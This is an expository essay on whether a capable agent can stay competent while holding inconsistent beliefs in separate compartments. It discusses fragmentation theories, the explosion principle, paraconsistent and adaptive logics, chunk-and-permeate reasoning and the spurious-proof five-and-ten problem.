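# Can a highly capable agent stay competent while holding inconsistent beliefs in separate compartments?

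## What inconsistent and compartmentalized beliefs are

An agent has inconsistent beliefs when its beliefs cannot all be true. It has compartmentalized beliefs when it uses some of them in one kind of situation and others elsewhere, so it may never consider two conflicting beliefs together. Both are common. *The Fragmented Mind* (Aronowitz, 2023), a review of a book of essays on the subject, describes someone who knows in a biological context that sea cucumbers are animals related to starfish, but takes them for vegetables when they appear on a menu.

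It is less obvious whether an agent in this state can also be highly capable. In classical logic, a single contradiction implies every statement, a rule known as explosion. An agent with inconsistent beliefs that applied this rule freely could learn nothing from them. Yet people contradict themselves and still do skilled work. In debates about artificial intelligence, some argue that a machine with a flawed concept of value would also have a flawed picture of the world, and so could not be very capable. That argument depends on errors spreading from one part of an agent's beliefs to the rest, which compartments might prevent. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought his field worried about consistency too early. In *Logical vs. Analogical* he blamed that worry for systems that could not handle exceptions or use approximate knowledge, though he allowed that consistency would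 eventually be a proper concern.

### Belief, credence, consistency, closure and coherence

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case. Most beliefs are mundane and rarely thought about, such as the belief that one has a head, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe beliefs as fixed points in deliberation. Someone who believes that it is raining relies on that whenever it is relevant to her reasoning, and acts in ways that would satisfy her desires if it were true. A belief is therefore a stored state that an agent treats as true when it reasons and acts. The definition does not specify whether the agent is a person or a machine.

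Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). For example, if Ann thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her credence that it is open is 0.75. She should then pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed.

An example from *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) shows how the remaining terms differ. Egan reports that a friend was watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the house lost power. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and flipped the switch on the computer. It didn't turn on, and the friend immediately realized that it couldn't have without power.

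Suppose the friend believed that the house had no power and that the computer ran on the house's power. These beliefs were consistent because both could be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* defines a set of claims as consistent if all of them are true in at least one possible world, meaning a complete way things might be. A set of beliefs is closed if it contains everything it logically implies. The friend's beliefs were not closed, because they did not include the conclusion that the computer would not start. If the friend also believed that the computer would start, the three beliefs would be inconsistent, even though any two of them could be true together.

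The matching standard for credences is coherence, which means obeying the axioms of probability. Suppose the friend had a credence of 0.95 that the power was out and 0.95 that the computer needed that power to start. The computer could start only if at least one of these claims were false, and the chance of that is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, so a credence of 0.8 that it would start would be incoherent. Preferences are also called coherent when they obey the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea violates those axioms.

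Closure is a much stronger requirement than consistency. An agent whose beliefs were closed under logical consequence would be logically omniscient, meaning it would believe every theorem that followed from the axioms it accepted, including theorems nobody has proved. No finite agent is logically omniscient, so an inconsistency can go unnoticed for years because the agent has never drawn the conclusion that would expose it.

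### Error, contradiction, wavering and unwelcome aims

People often call an agent inconsistent when it has some other fault, most simply a false belief. Someone who thinks that salmon and whales are both fish is wrong about whales, but her beliefs are consistent with each other. Even a large body of false beliefs can be consistent. Tests of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can distinguish the two faults. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), for example, scored the accuracy of models' answers and their logical coherence separately.

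Contradictory beliefs are inconsistent in the strict sense. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent who believes that Paris is in France and at the same time believes that it is not. The beliefs must be held at the same time, because someone who believed one thing last year and believes the opposite today may have learned something. Hofweber and colleagues treat how beliefs change over time as a separate question from how beliefs held at the same time should fit together.

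An agent may also answer the same question differently on different occasions, and the behaviour alone does not show why. The agent may have changed its mind, for example, or may recall the information only sometimes. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe Jack, who cannot say who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, however, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. Jack has a single piece of information that the second question brings to mind and the first does not, and he has no belief that contradicts it.

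Answers may also clash because of noise. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the hidden werewolf in a party game, and how a social science experiment came out. Some requests were for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all of a model's answers on a case with one number, which they interpreted as its degree of belief. This worked well for highly capable models. A number inferred from the probability answers predicted the decisions, and vice versa, with a ranking accuracy of roughly 0.8 to 0.95 (chance is 0.5). Two clashing answers may therefore be imperfect readings of one underlying belief, so counting clashes will overstate how much a model contradicts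 itself.

Some conflicting answers do come from contradictory beliefs that the agent consults under different wordings. The pattern of answers is the best guide. Answers that change reliably with the setting suggest two beliefs, while answers that vary within one setting suggest noise. It would be a mistake to settle the question by definition. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* adopts a behavioural test on which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim when asked. By that test, a model whose answers vary has no belief on the subject, so it could hardly ever count as holding two that conflict.

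Finally, an agent may have an objective that other people dislike. An objective is the standard by which an agent ranks outcomes when it chooses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who believes something false has made a mistake, but a person who wants something that is not the case has not made that kind of mistake. A man who cares about bottle caps above everything else may have true and consistent beliefs about bottle caps and about how odd his neighbours find him. His preferences could be incoherent if they ran in a circle, but not merely because other people dislike them. The same holds for a machine that accurately predicts what people value but ranks outcomes by something else. Whether such a machine has a false belief about value is disputed, and describing it that way would assume the answer.

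### Compartments, and local and global consistency

A compartment is a part of an agent's beliefs that the agent consults in some conditions and not in others. Philosophers usually call it a "fragment", and *The fragmented mind* (Borgoni, Kindermann and Onofri) collects many of their theories. Elga and Rayo give the most usable definition, based on what they call an access table. Each row lists a situation in which the agent must choose or answer, and the information immediately available to the agent in that situation. In Jack's table, the row for "given a name, asked for the apartment" contains the fact about Beatrice Ogden, but the row for "given the apartment, asked for a name" contains nothing relevant.

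The rows need not correspond to separate parts of a brain or a program, so Norby objects in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments does not refer to anything psychological. This objection has limited bearing on competence, which depends on which beliefs guide which actions, whatever mechanism is responsible. A related but more serious worry is that a theorist who can make the rows as narrow as they like can fit an access table to any behaviour, and the table then merely lists what the agent did. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this danger, as does Egan. A compartment should therefore cover a recognizable range of situations if it is to explain anything.

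The conditions in the table must include the kind of behaviour involved, because time and place alone don't define that range. Egan adapts a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in which Ron plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. Ron's play and his advice draw on different beliefs at the same moment.

The best-known example of conflicting compartments comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who reported that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway tracks ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan adds that Lewis would point across the street if asked for north while walking on it, and along the tracks if asked on the train. He behaved as if he had two consistent maps and used one at a time, rather than hesitating or pointing at random, as one might expect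 of someone whose beliefs could not all be true.

Most of the argument depends on the distinction between local and global consistency. An agent is locally consistent on a task if the beliefs it consults for that task could all be true together. It is globally consistent if all of its beliefs, across every task, could be true together. Global consistency guarantees local consistency on every task, but an agent can be locally consistent on separate tasks and still be globally inconsistent, as Lewis was on the street and on the train. He would have had trouble only with a task that used both maps, such as sketching the whole town with an arrow for north. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo extend the idea to credences by giving an agent a family of credence functions, one for each condition of choice, instead of a single function for everything.

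Engineers have deliberately built AI systems that keep inconsistent beliefs in separate compartments. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) describes a system that stores its knowledge in "microtheories", bundles of statements that are each internally consistent. Two incompatible models of physics can sit in separate microtheories, and the system can query either one. Deductions also take less work, because the system need only search the relevant microtheory. Cyc, a much older project to write down common-sense knowledge for computers, had about 10,000 named contexts according to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). A system can therefore work with beliefs that are consistent locally but not globally, at least when it is designed to. Engineers must place statements carefully, because microtheories inherit statements from those above them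 in a hierarchy, and a statement placed too high reaches every microtheory below, including those where it does not belong. No engineer has decided which beliefs go where in a person or in a network that learned from data.

### What "highly capable" means

Here, an agent is highly capable if it succeeds at many kinds of task, including kinds that are new to it. This definition follows Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), who in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and count it as more general the wider the range of goals and environments. New tasks matter especially for an agent with compartmentalized beliefs because it can have a separate set of beliefs for each task it has practised, but a new task may require beliefs it has never used together.

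Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that no single scale ranks agents by intelligence. There are very many possible goals and environments and no natural way to list or weight them, so any score depends on a choice of weights, and another choice, about as plausible, would give a different result. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and poor at others, with errors that few people would make. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, and nobody concludes from optical illusions that humans lack general intelligence. Similarly, a brilliant result on one test, such as an IQ test, does not establish broad ability.

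A glaring contradiction in one area, then, does not by itself show that an agent is incompetent overall. The argument supports little beyond that, because it concerns uneven ability, and an agent's ability can be uneven through ignorance without any contradiction. The argument is also weaker the more closely different abilities go together, which is an empirical matter. Smolin and Wilder ordered their models by a single published capability index and found that higher-ranked models generally gave more predictable answers, so a crude ranking can be informative even if no ranking is uniquely correct.

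### Three claims about consistency and competence

"Competence requires consistency" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

The necessity claim is that competence requires global consistency. One clear counterexample would refute it, and Lewis, among the most accomplished philosophers of his century, appears to be one. A defender can reply that the beliefs behind his philosophical work were consistent even if his beliefs about geography were not. But a defender who says this no longer requires global consistency, only local consistency.

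One claim is that inconsistency always carries some disadvantage, even for an agent who remains competent. Lewis's maps do not refute this, since he might one day have got lost. The preface paradox is a harder test. Lai's *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* introduces it through Anna, who has written a history book. After years of study, Anna believes each assertion in the book, but she also believes that it contains a mistake, because she knows she is fallible. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable. If the book makes 500 assertions, each with a 0.99 chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that it contains no mistake is below 1 percent. Anna's credences can be coherent while her beliefs are inconsistent, and she could restore consistency only by giving up a well-supported assertion or her belief that the book contains a mistake. Many philosophers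 conclude that beliefs can be individually rational and jointly inconsistent. Lai argues that no rational beliefs in the case are really inconsistent, so even this popular example of harmless inconsistency is disputed.

The tendency claim is that agents generally become less inconsistent as they become more competent, so a few exceptions do not refute it. Smolin and Wilder's results support it, with two reservations. First, their requests varied the wording and the decision but concerned only one unknown at a time, so they measured agreement about a single question rather than consistency across everything a model believes. Second, the trend does not show whether consistency helps to produce ability or better training produces both. Even a very regular trend would not establish the necessity claim, because the most capable agents might still hold a few contradictory beliefs that their tasks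 seldom bring together.

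## The explosion principle and the logics that block it

The most direct argument that competence requires global consistency rests on explosion, the rule in classical logic that a contradiction implies every claim. An agent with one pair of contradictory beliefs would have to accept every claim along with its denial, and could not use its beliefs to choose between actions. People who contradict themselves do not end up like this, so either they do not infer everything their beliefs imply, or classical logic is the wrong standard for an agent with conflicting information.

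### From a contradiction to any statement

Let P be "the shop is open" and Q be "the Moon is made of cheese". The usual derivation has five lines:

1. P and not-P. (The contradiction, as a premise.)
2. P. (From line 1, by simplification: "A and B" implies A, and likewise B.)
3. P or Q. (From line 2, by addition: A implies "A or B", whatever B is.)
4. Not-P. (From line 1, by simplification.)
5. Therefore Q. (From lines 3 and 4, by disjunctive syllogism: "A or B" and "not-A" together imply B.)

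Each rule looks harmless. Someone who knows that her keys are in her coat or her bag, and doesn't find them in the coat, uses disjunctive syllogism to conclude that they are in the bag. In the derivation, though, the rule eliminates P from "P or Q" because of line 4, even though line 2 still asserts P. The derivation works for any Q, so the same five lines also prove that the Moon is not made of cheese.

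According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion. William of Soissons discovered this derivation in the twelfth century, and a school of logicians in fifteenth-century Cologne resisted it by rejecting disjunctive syllogism. Explosion became standard only in the late nineteenth century, when logic took its mathematical form. On the modern account, an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Contradictory premises cannot all be true, so any argument from them is valid. Many medieval logicians held instead that the meaning of the premises must contain that of the conclusion, so contradictory claims about the shop's opening hours would not entail anything about the Moon.

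### One false sum

An example from arithmetic makes the damage more concrete. Suppose someone keeps all the usual rules of arithmetic but adds 222 + 222 = 555, a false sum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used in arguments about machines.

If 222 + 222 = 555, then 444 = 555, because ordinary arithmetic implies that 222 + 222 = 444. Subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111. Adding any number n to both sides gives n = n + 111, so 5 equals 116, which equals 227. Whole numbers that differ by a multiple of 111 become equal, leaving at most 111 different numbers.

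That is a great deal of damage, but it isn't total. Mathematicians deliberately use this kind of arithmetic, which works like a clock with 111 hours. On that clock, 222 + 222 = 555 is correct because 444 and 555 are both whole turns of the dial, but 2 + 2 is still 4 and not 5. A shopkeeper who used it to check her sums would catch most mistakes, though she could not tell a bill for 5 dollars from a bill for 116.

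Division finishes the job. Ordinary arithmetic allows division by 111, and dividing both sides of 0 = 111 by 111 gives 0 = 1. Multiplying by any number then makes that number equal to zero, so all numbers are equal. (Clock arithmetic escapes this because 111 is zero on the clock, and nobody may divide by zero.)

Adding 0 = 111 to the standard axioms for whole numbers also produces a contradiction. Under one of those axioms, no whole number comes just before zero. But 110 comes just before 111, so if 0 = 111, then 110 comes just before zero. The system now implies both a statement and its negation, and by explosion, it also implies every other statement that the language of arithmetic can express.

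The derivation used explosion only at the very end. Subtraction, addition and division had already made the numbers equal to each other, and each of those steps was about numbers, with no irrelevant Q. An agent could therefore refuse to infer arbitrary conclusions from contradictions and still do itself serious harm with a false sum. But the harm occurs only if someone carries out the steps. A pupil who has memorized 555 as the answer to one question, and works out every other sum normally, gets one answer wrong.

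### What follows and what to infer

The pupil illustrates a distinction that Harman (1984) drew in *Logic and Reasoning*. Logic concerns which statements follow from which, while reasoning, in Harman's sense, is a procedure for adding and removing beliefs. Modus ponens, the rule that P and "if P then Q" together imply Q, has no exceptions, but it is not a rule about what to believe. Suppose a cook believes that the oven is on and that the kitchen is hot whenever the oven is on, and then walks into a cold kitchen. She should check the oven rather than conclude that the kitchen is hot.

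Harman adds that a finite mind has no room for all the consequences of its beliefs, most of which are trivial. In *Change in View* (1986), he turned this into the principle that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities. He used it against the view that people ought to believe everything their beliefs imply, as Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022) recount in *In Defense of Clutter*, a reply to Harman. Anyone who accepts even a weak form of the principle has a reason not to infer "P or the Moon is made of cheese" from P.

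Harman also denies that people must always remove a contradiction once they find it. He thinks someone who sees no easy way to repair her beliefs, and lacks the time or ability to find the best one, should sometimes live with the contradiction and try to stop it from affecting her other beliefs. He thinks most people should treat paradoxes this way, because removing every threat of inconsistency could mean giving up too much that they have good reason to keep.

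In practice, then, explosion would require unusual behavior from an agent. The agent would have to retrieve P and not-P together while working on one problem, then apply addition and disjunctive syllogism without restriction even though the conflict was obvious. It would also need a reason to derive Q in particular, since addition can attach any statement to P. A customer who notices that she believes both that the shop is open and that it is closed phones the shop to check, rather than deriving an arbitrary conclusion from the contradiction.

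A database program that answers questions by searching for proofs can derive unrelated conclusions from contradictory records. Its records may conflict because clerks make mistakes and sources disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that no general procedure is guaranteed to find every contradiction. When a user asks whether a statement is true, the program tries to prove it, commonly by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. If the records already contain one, the search can succeed whatever the statement is, and the program will answer yes.

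Tanaka disputes Harman's separation of logic from reasoning, arguing first that anyone who rejects explosion as invalid should also reject the separation, and then against Harman directly. The disagreement bears more on whether classical logic is at fault than on whether an agent can avoid explosion. If Harman is right, an agent can accept classical logic without drawing its sillier conclusions. If logic does govern reasoning, explosion is a bad rule to reason by, which is a reason to change the logic.

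### An agent that proves it should take less money

Explosion causes a real problem for agents that search for proofs about their own actions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the problem in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In their example, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program and the rules of the situation. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

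Given enough time to search, the agent takes the five, even though its design looks safe. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing." Suppose S is provable. The agent will then find the proof and take the five, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten, and classical logic counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, any system of the relevant kind that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore proves S, and takes the five because it has proved that it gets nothing if it takes the ten.

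Explosion occurs in the second half of S. The agent supposes that it takes the ten, which contradicts what it can prove about its own behaviour, and any payoff follows from that contradiction, including zero. All the conditions for explosion hold: the agent uses the proof and the supposition in the same calculation, the rules are unrestricted, and the choice gives it a reason to derive a payoff. Yet the agent's beliefs are already globally consistent, and everything it proves is true, so requiring consistency would not help. The trouble comes from reasoning without restriction about something that it can prove will not happen.

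Vladimir Slepnev, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem first. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, a theory of how such agents should choose.) Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that the result holds only if the agent knows a good deal about the order in which it searches for proofs. Without this condition, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the ten, which would be a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that tries short proofs first will take the ten in the simple version. But if someone rewrites the situation in an equivalent, more complicated form, the shortest proof is again misleading.

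Uncertainty does not reliably help. An agent that is 95 percent sure of its situation can go through the same argument on the assumption that it is right. Vladimir Nesov's more effective repair is known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. If the proof system proves only truths, no such proof can exist, so the agent never gets the false supposition that the argument needs. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for one simple class of agents, this is the only search strategy that guarantees the best choice. The drawback is that the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and Benson-Tilsen is unsure whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own program.

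Demski and Garrabrant do not expect intelligent machines to lose money in this way. They find the problem interesting because people take the ten without difficulty, even when they know they will, and nobody can yet say exactly how.

### Letting a statement be both true and false

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply everything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, the motivation is that someone who uses such a logic can call a theory inconsistent without meaning that it is absurd. Most paraconsistent logicians accept classical reasoning wherever the information is consistent. They disagree about which step to reject in the classical derivation of an arbitrary statement from a contradiction.

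The philosopher Graham Priest gives up the last line. In his Logic of Paradox, or LP, which uses a method first proposed by Florencio Asenjo, a statement can be true only, false only, or both. Negation swaps truth and falsity, so the negation of a statement that is both is also both. "P or Q" is at least true if either part is at least true. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are at least true. Disjunctive syllogism could therefore fail only where Q is false only, which leaves three cases to check:

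| P | Q | P or Q | Not-P | Both premises at least true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true only | false only | true only | false only | no |
| both | false only | both | both | yes |
| false only | false only | false only | true only | no |

The middle row is the counterexample because "P or Q" and "not-P" are both at least true there, while Q is plainly false. The step to Q is therefore invalid, so the contradiction remains but nothing about the Moon follows from it.

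Priest believes that some contradictions are true. His standard example is the sentence "this sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is not true, and not true if it is. David Lewis rejects this in *Logic for Equivocators*, holding that no truth could have a true negation. He admits that he is being dogmatic and cannot defend his position against someone who questions so much.

An agent can use such a logic without taking a side, because the truth values can describe what it has been told. Nuel Belnap designed a version for a computer that receives reports from several sources. The computer marks a statement "true" if some source has asserted it and none has denied it, "false" if some source has denied it and none has asserted it, "both" if it has been asserted and denied, and "none" if no source has reported on it. Suppose one clerk records that a flight leaves from gate 4 and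 another records that it does not. Asked whether the flight leaves from gate 4, the computer answers "both", and it can still answer questions about other flights. In *How a Computer Should Think*, Belnap proposes only that this four-valued logic should sometimes be used.

An obvious objection is that these logics invalidate good inferences. People use disjunctive syllogism to find their keys, and mechanics use it to find faults. LP also invalidates modus ponens if "if P then Q" means "not-P or Q". When P is both true and false and Q is only false, the conditional is both true and false, so the premises hold but the conclusion does not.

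The false sum 222 + 222 = 555 shows what an agent gains and loses by this. Logicians have built inconsistent models of arithmetic that contain only finitely many numbers. In one of them, the numbers from 0 to 443 are all distinct, and from 444 onwards they run in a circle of 111, so that 444 and 555 are the same number. In this model the false sum is both true and false, every truth of ordinary arithmetic is still true (though some are also false), and 0 = 111 is only false. Subtracting 444 from both sides of 444 = 555 would give 0 = 111, but that step relies on a conditional (if two numbers are equal after the addition of 444, they were equal before), and LP does not allow the step from that conditional to its conclusion. The agent can therefore still tell 5 from 116, but it can no longer subtract without first checking that the step is safe.

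Adaptive logics, which the Belgian logician Diderik Batens pioneered, answer the complaint by making the lost rules available on credit. A reasoner assumes that each statement behaves consistently until the reasoning shows otherwise, and then withdraws whatever depended on that assumption. Suppose a night guard has these reports:

- The alarm went off.
- If the alarm went off, someone is in the building.
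- If someone is in the building, the lights are on.
- The lights are not on.
- Either the lights are on or the power is out.

From the last two reports he infers, by disjunctive syllogism, that the power is out. He then works out that the first three imply that the lights are on. His information about the lights is now contradictory, so he takes back the conclusion about the power. If the alarm had stayed quiet, he would have kept that conclusion. Priest changed LP in a similar way, so that it keeps disjunctive syllogism whenever the premises are consistent.

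This reply recovers most everyday reasoning but makes its conclusions less certain. In some adaptive logics, no mechanical procedure will list all the conclusions that survive, so the guard may never know that he is finished. That seems tolerable, since people act on conclusions they may later have to withdraw.

### Reasoning from consistent parts

Lewis had a second objection, which applies to Belnap's computer as well as to Priest. Lewis once held three inconsistent beliefs about the street and the railway in Princeton, but he never believed their conjunction. In his view, he held the beliefs separately, so he needed no special rule for handling contradictions. In such a case, the rule that A and B together imply "A and B" fails. Any inference from two premises can go wrong if the premises come from different parts of the agent's beliefs, even if the conclusion is relevant to them.

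The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski had built a logic on this principle decades earlier, in *A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems* (1948). He wanted a system in which contradictions would not always imply everything, but which would be rich enough for practical inference (Mirek, 2021, *Relevant paraconsistent logic*). In *Discussive Logic*, De Martin Polo calls Jaśkowski's logic the oldest known formulation of a paraconsistent logic, although two Russians, Vasil'év and Orlov, had published related systems that had no impact.

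Jaśkowski's model is a discussion in which each participant may be self-consistent while disagreeing with the others. A statement holds if at least one participant asserts it. If Anna says the shop is open (P) and Ben says it is closed (not-P), both statements hold, but their conjunction does not, because neither speaker asserts it. The derivation of explosion fails because its last step would combine Anna's "P or Q" with Ben's "not-P". Explosion would still follow if a single speaker asserted "P and not-P".

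Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor extended the idea in 1970 to any collection of statements, whoever made them. Their method uses the collection's maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent subsets that would become inconsistent if any other member were added. A conclusion follows if at least one such subset classically implies it. For example, call Lewis's beliefs Street (Nassau Street runs east–west), Railway (the railway runs north–south) and Parallel (the two are parallel). Any two are consistent but all three together are not, so the maximal consistent subsets are the three pairs. Street and Parallel imply that the railway runs east–west, and Railway implies that it runs north–south. Both conclusions follow, but their conjunction does not, and neither do arbitrary unrelated claims.

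That is still a lot of conflicting advice. A more cautious rule accepts only what every maximal consistent subset implies. This rule discards all three of Lewis's beliefs, because each is missing from one of the pairs. It leaves him with little more than the conclusion that at least two of them are true.

The results also depend on how the information is divided into entries. Suppose a clerk types three entries into a database: the flight leaves from gate 4, the flight is on time, and the flight does not leave from gate 4. Both maximal consistent subsets include the second entry, so the cautious rule keeps it. If the clerk had typed the same information but combined the first two entries into one sentence, one subset would contain that sentence and the other would contain only the denial about the gate. The cautious rule would then no longer yield that the flight is on time.

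One reply, by the Canadian logicians Ray Jennings and Peter Schotch, is to avoid relying on any single division. They find the smallest number of consistent parts into which the beliefs can be split, and accept a conclusion only if every split into that many parts has some part that implies it. Lewis's beliefs need two parts. Every split puts each of Street, Railway and Parallel in one part or the other, so he keeps all three. He cannot conclude that the railway runs east–west, because some splits separate Street from Parallel. This is a better result than either of the other rules gives. The drawback is that the rule also stops Lewis from combining some unrelated beliefs. If he also believes that it is Tuesday and that it is raining, some splits separate these beliefs, so he cannot conclude that it is a rainy Tuesday.

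Lewis has a different reply, which seems stronger for real agents. He says that something about how beliefs are stored or used keeps them from all appearing at once. On this account, the division is a fact about the agent that an observer can discover or get wrong, so a logician cannot simply choose the division that gives the nicest results. The logic then describes what a divided agent will infer, but does not guarantee that the division is a good one.

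Programmers themselves have to choose how to divide a system's beliefs, and some have made the division easy to inspect. *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* describes a 1976 system by Shapiro and Wand that records the assumptions behind every conclusion. Programmers can use these records to keep contradictory contexts separate. They can also trace a contradiction to the assumptions that produced it, and any repair has to start with those assumptions.

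### Letting some conclusions through

Strict separation is too strict for much skilled work. Scientists have sometimes used one assumption in the first half of a calculation and its opposite in the second half, and got the right answer. The standard example is the early calculus. To find the slope of the curve x² at a point, a seventeenth-century mathematician would increase x by an infinitely small amount h and divide the change in x² by h:

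((x + h)² − x²) / h = (2xh + h²) / h = 2x + h

The mathematician divided by h, which requires that h is not zero, then dropped the leftover h as if it were zero and got the correct slope, 2x. Keeping the two assumptions about h in separate steps avoids a contradiction, but the method gives an answer only because the result of the first step can be used in the second.

Brown and Priest (2004), in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I*, model this by dividing information into chunks and allowing a limited amount to pass between them. For x², the algebra is done in a chunk containing the assumption that h is not zero. The resulting equation, slope = 2x + h, passes into a second chunk containing the assumption that h is zero, so the slope there is 2x. The assumption that h is not zero must stay in the first chunk, and so must the earlier expressions that divide by h,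 which would mean division by zero in the second.

In the general procedure, each chunk starts with all the classical consequences of its own statements. It then receives the derived statements that each other chunk is allowed to pass to it, and again takes all the consequences. This repeats without limit, and the reasoner reads the final conclusions from one designated chunk. Classical logic applies inside every chunk, so the reasoner can still use disjunctive syllogism. Avoiding explosion depends on which statements are allowed to pass, and Brown and Priest give results on when each chunk stays consistent.

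Other sciences have needed something similar. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an electron circles the nucleus without radiating energy, but Maxwell's equations, which the theory also used, imply that an electron accelerating in this way must radiate. Physicists did not infer every statement from this contradiction, and Bohr's model is now a standard example of a fruitful inconsistent theory. Benham, Mortensen and Priest (2014), in *Chunk and permeate iii*, reconstruct another case, the physicist Paul Dirac's delta function, which is zero everywhere except at one point but encloses an area of one, something no ordinary function can do. Laurent Schwartz supplied a rigorous and apparently consistent theory, but Benham and colleagues point out that this took thirty years and made the subject considerably more complicated.

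These cases are strong evidence against the claim that competence requires global consistency, because the people involved were among the most capable in their fields and were working on the subject of the contradiction. They are weaker evidence for any particular logic, because the mathematicians and physicists rarely said which rules they were following. They may have reasoned classically and stopped before deriving absurd conclusions from the contradiction, as Harman would expect.

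Changing the logic alone may not be enough to block explosion in the early calculus. Heyninck, Verdée and Heeffer, in *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus*, show that one reconstruction, which weakens only the rules for negation, still implies everything. This could happen through substitution. If a system states both that h × (1/h) = 1 and that h = 0, then 0 × (1/h) = 1. Zero times anything is zero, so 0 = 1 follows without any rule about negation. To prevent this, something has to keep the two statements about h from being used in the same derivation.

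Heyninck and colleagues find conceptual and technical faults in chunk and permeate as well. One difficulty is that Brown and Priest already knew that the slope in the example is 2x, and could place the boundary between the chunks to get that result. An agent facing a new problem can't do this because it doesn't know the answer. Heyninck and colleagues suggest an adaptive logic in which a statement may pass between chunks on the assumption that this causes no contradiction. The agent can follow that rule before it knows the answer, but the rule won't catch a mistake that happens to be consistent, such as a wrong slope.

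### Which belief to act on

Suppose the traveller with the disputed flight asks which gate to go to. Belnap's computer answers that "gate 4" is both true and false. In Jaśkowski's discussion, one participant says it is gate 4 and another denies it. Rescher and Manor's method returns one maximal consistent subset for each answer. None of these responses is wrong, but she still doesn't know where to go. Blocking explosion prevents a conflict about the gate from becoming a conflict about everything, but does not resolve it.

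Defenders can fairly reply that a logic was never meant to choose between conflicting reports. That choice takes information about the sources, such as which clerk is more reliable or whose entry is more recent, and the theory of belief revision covers how an agent should use it. A paraconsistent logic helps by keeping the rest of the agent's beliefs usable until the conflict is resolved. It may also help the agent identify an action that is sensible either way. If the traveller knows that gates 4 and 5 are next to each other and that the flight uses one of them, she can walk towards them before she knows which one it is.

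Chunk and permeate goes further, because the designated chunk settles the conflict for the purpose at hand. In the calculus, the assumption that h is zero governs the final answer. But Brown and Priest chose which assumption would govern when they set up the chunks, and the logic only applies their choice. In the thirty years before Schwartz's theory, physicists who used the delta function had no consistent theory to rely on, so they had to judge which steps to trust one calculation at a time.

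## Belief divided into compartments

The logics that block explosion govern what a reasoner infers from conflicting beliefs. Theories of divided belief concern an earlier stage, when an agent retrieves only some of its beliefs. If the agent never retrieves two conflicting beliefs together, it can reason classically and still avoid absurd conclusions.

### Two maps of Princeton

The standard example is still the three beliefs about Princeton that Lewis reported in 1982: the street runs roughly east–west, the railway runs roughly north–south, and the two are roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs are true, the street and the railway differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so the third is false.

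In Egan's version of the case, each belief guides a different action:

| Situation | Belief that guides him | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street, asked for north | The street runs east–west | Points across the street |
| On the train, asked for north | The railway runs north–south | Points along the track |
| At either one, heading for the other | The two are parallel | Sets off at right angles |

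Lewis always uses the belief that the street and the railway are parallel, but he uses the other two beliefs at different times. On the street, he has a map on which both run east–west, and on the train he has one on which both run north–south. Each map is consistent. While he is on the street, he can infer anything that follows from the first map, including that the railway runs east–west, without deriving a contradiction, because his belief that the railway runs north–south is part of the other map.

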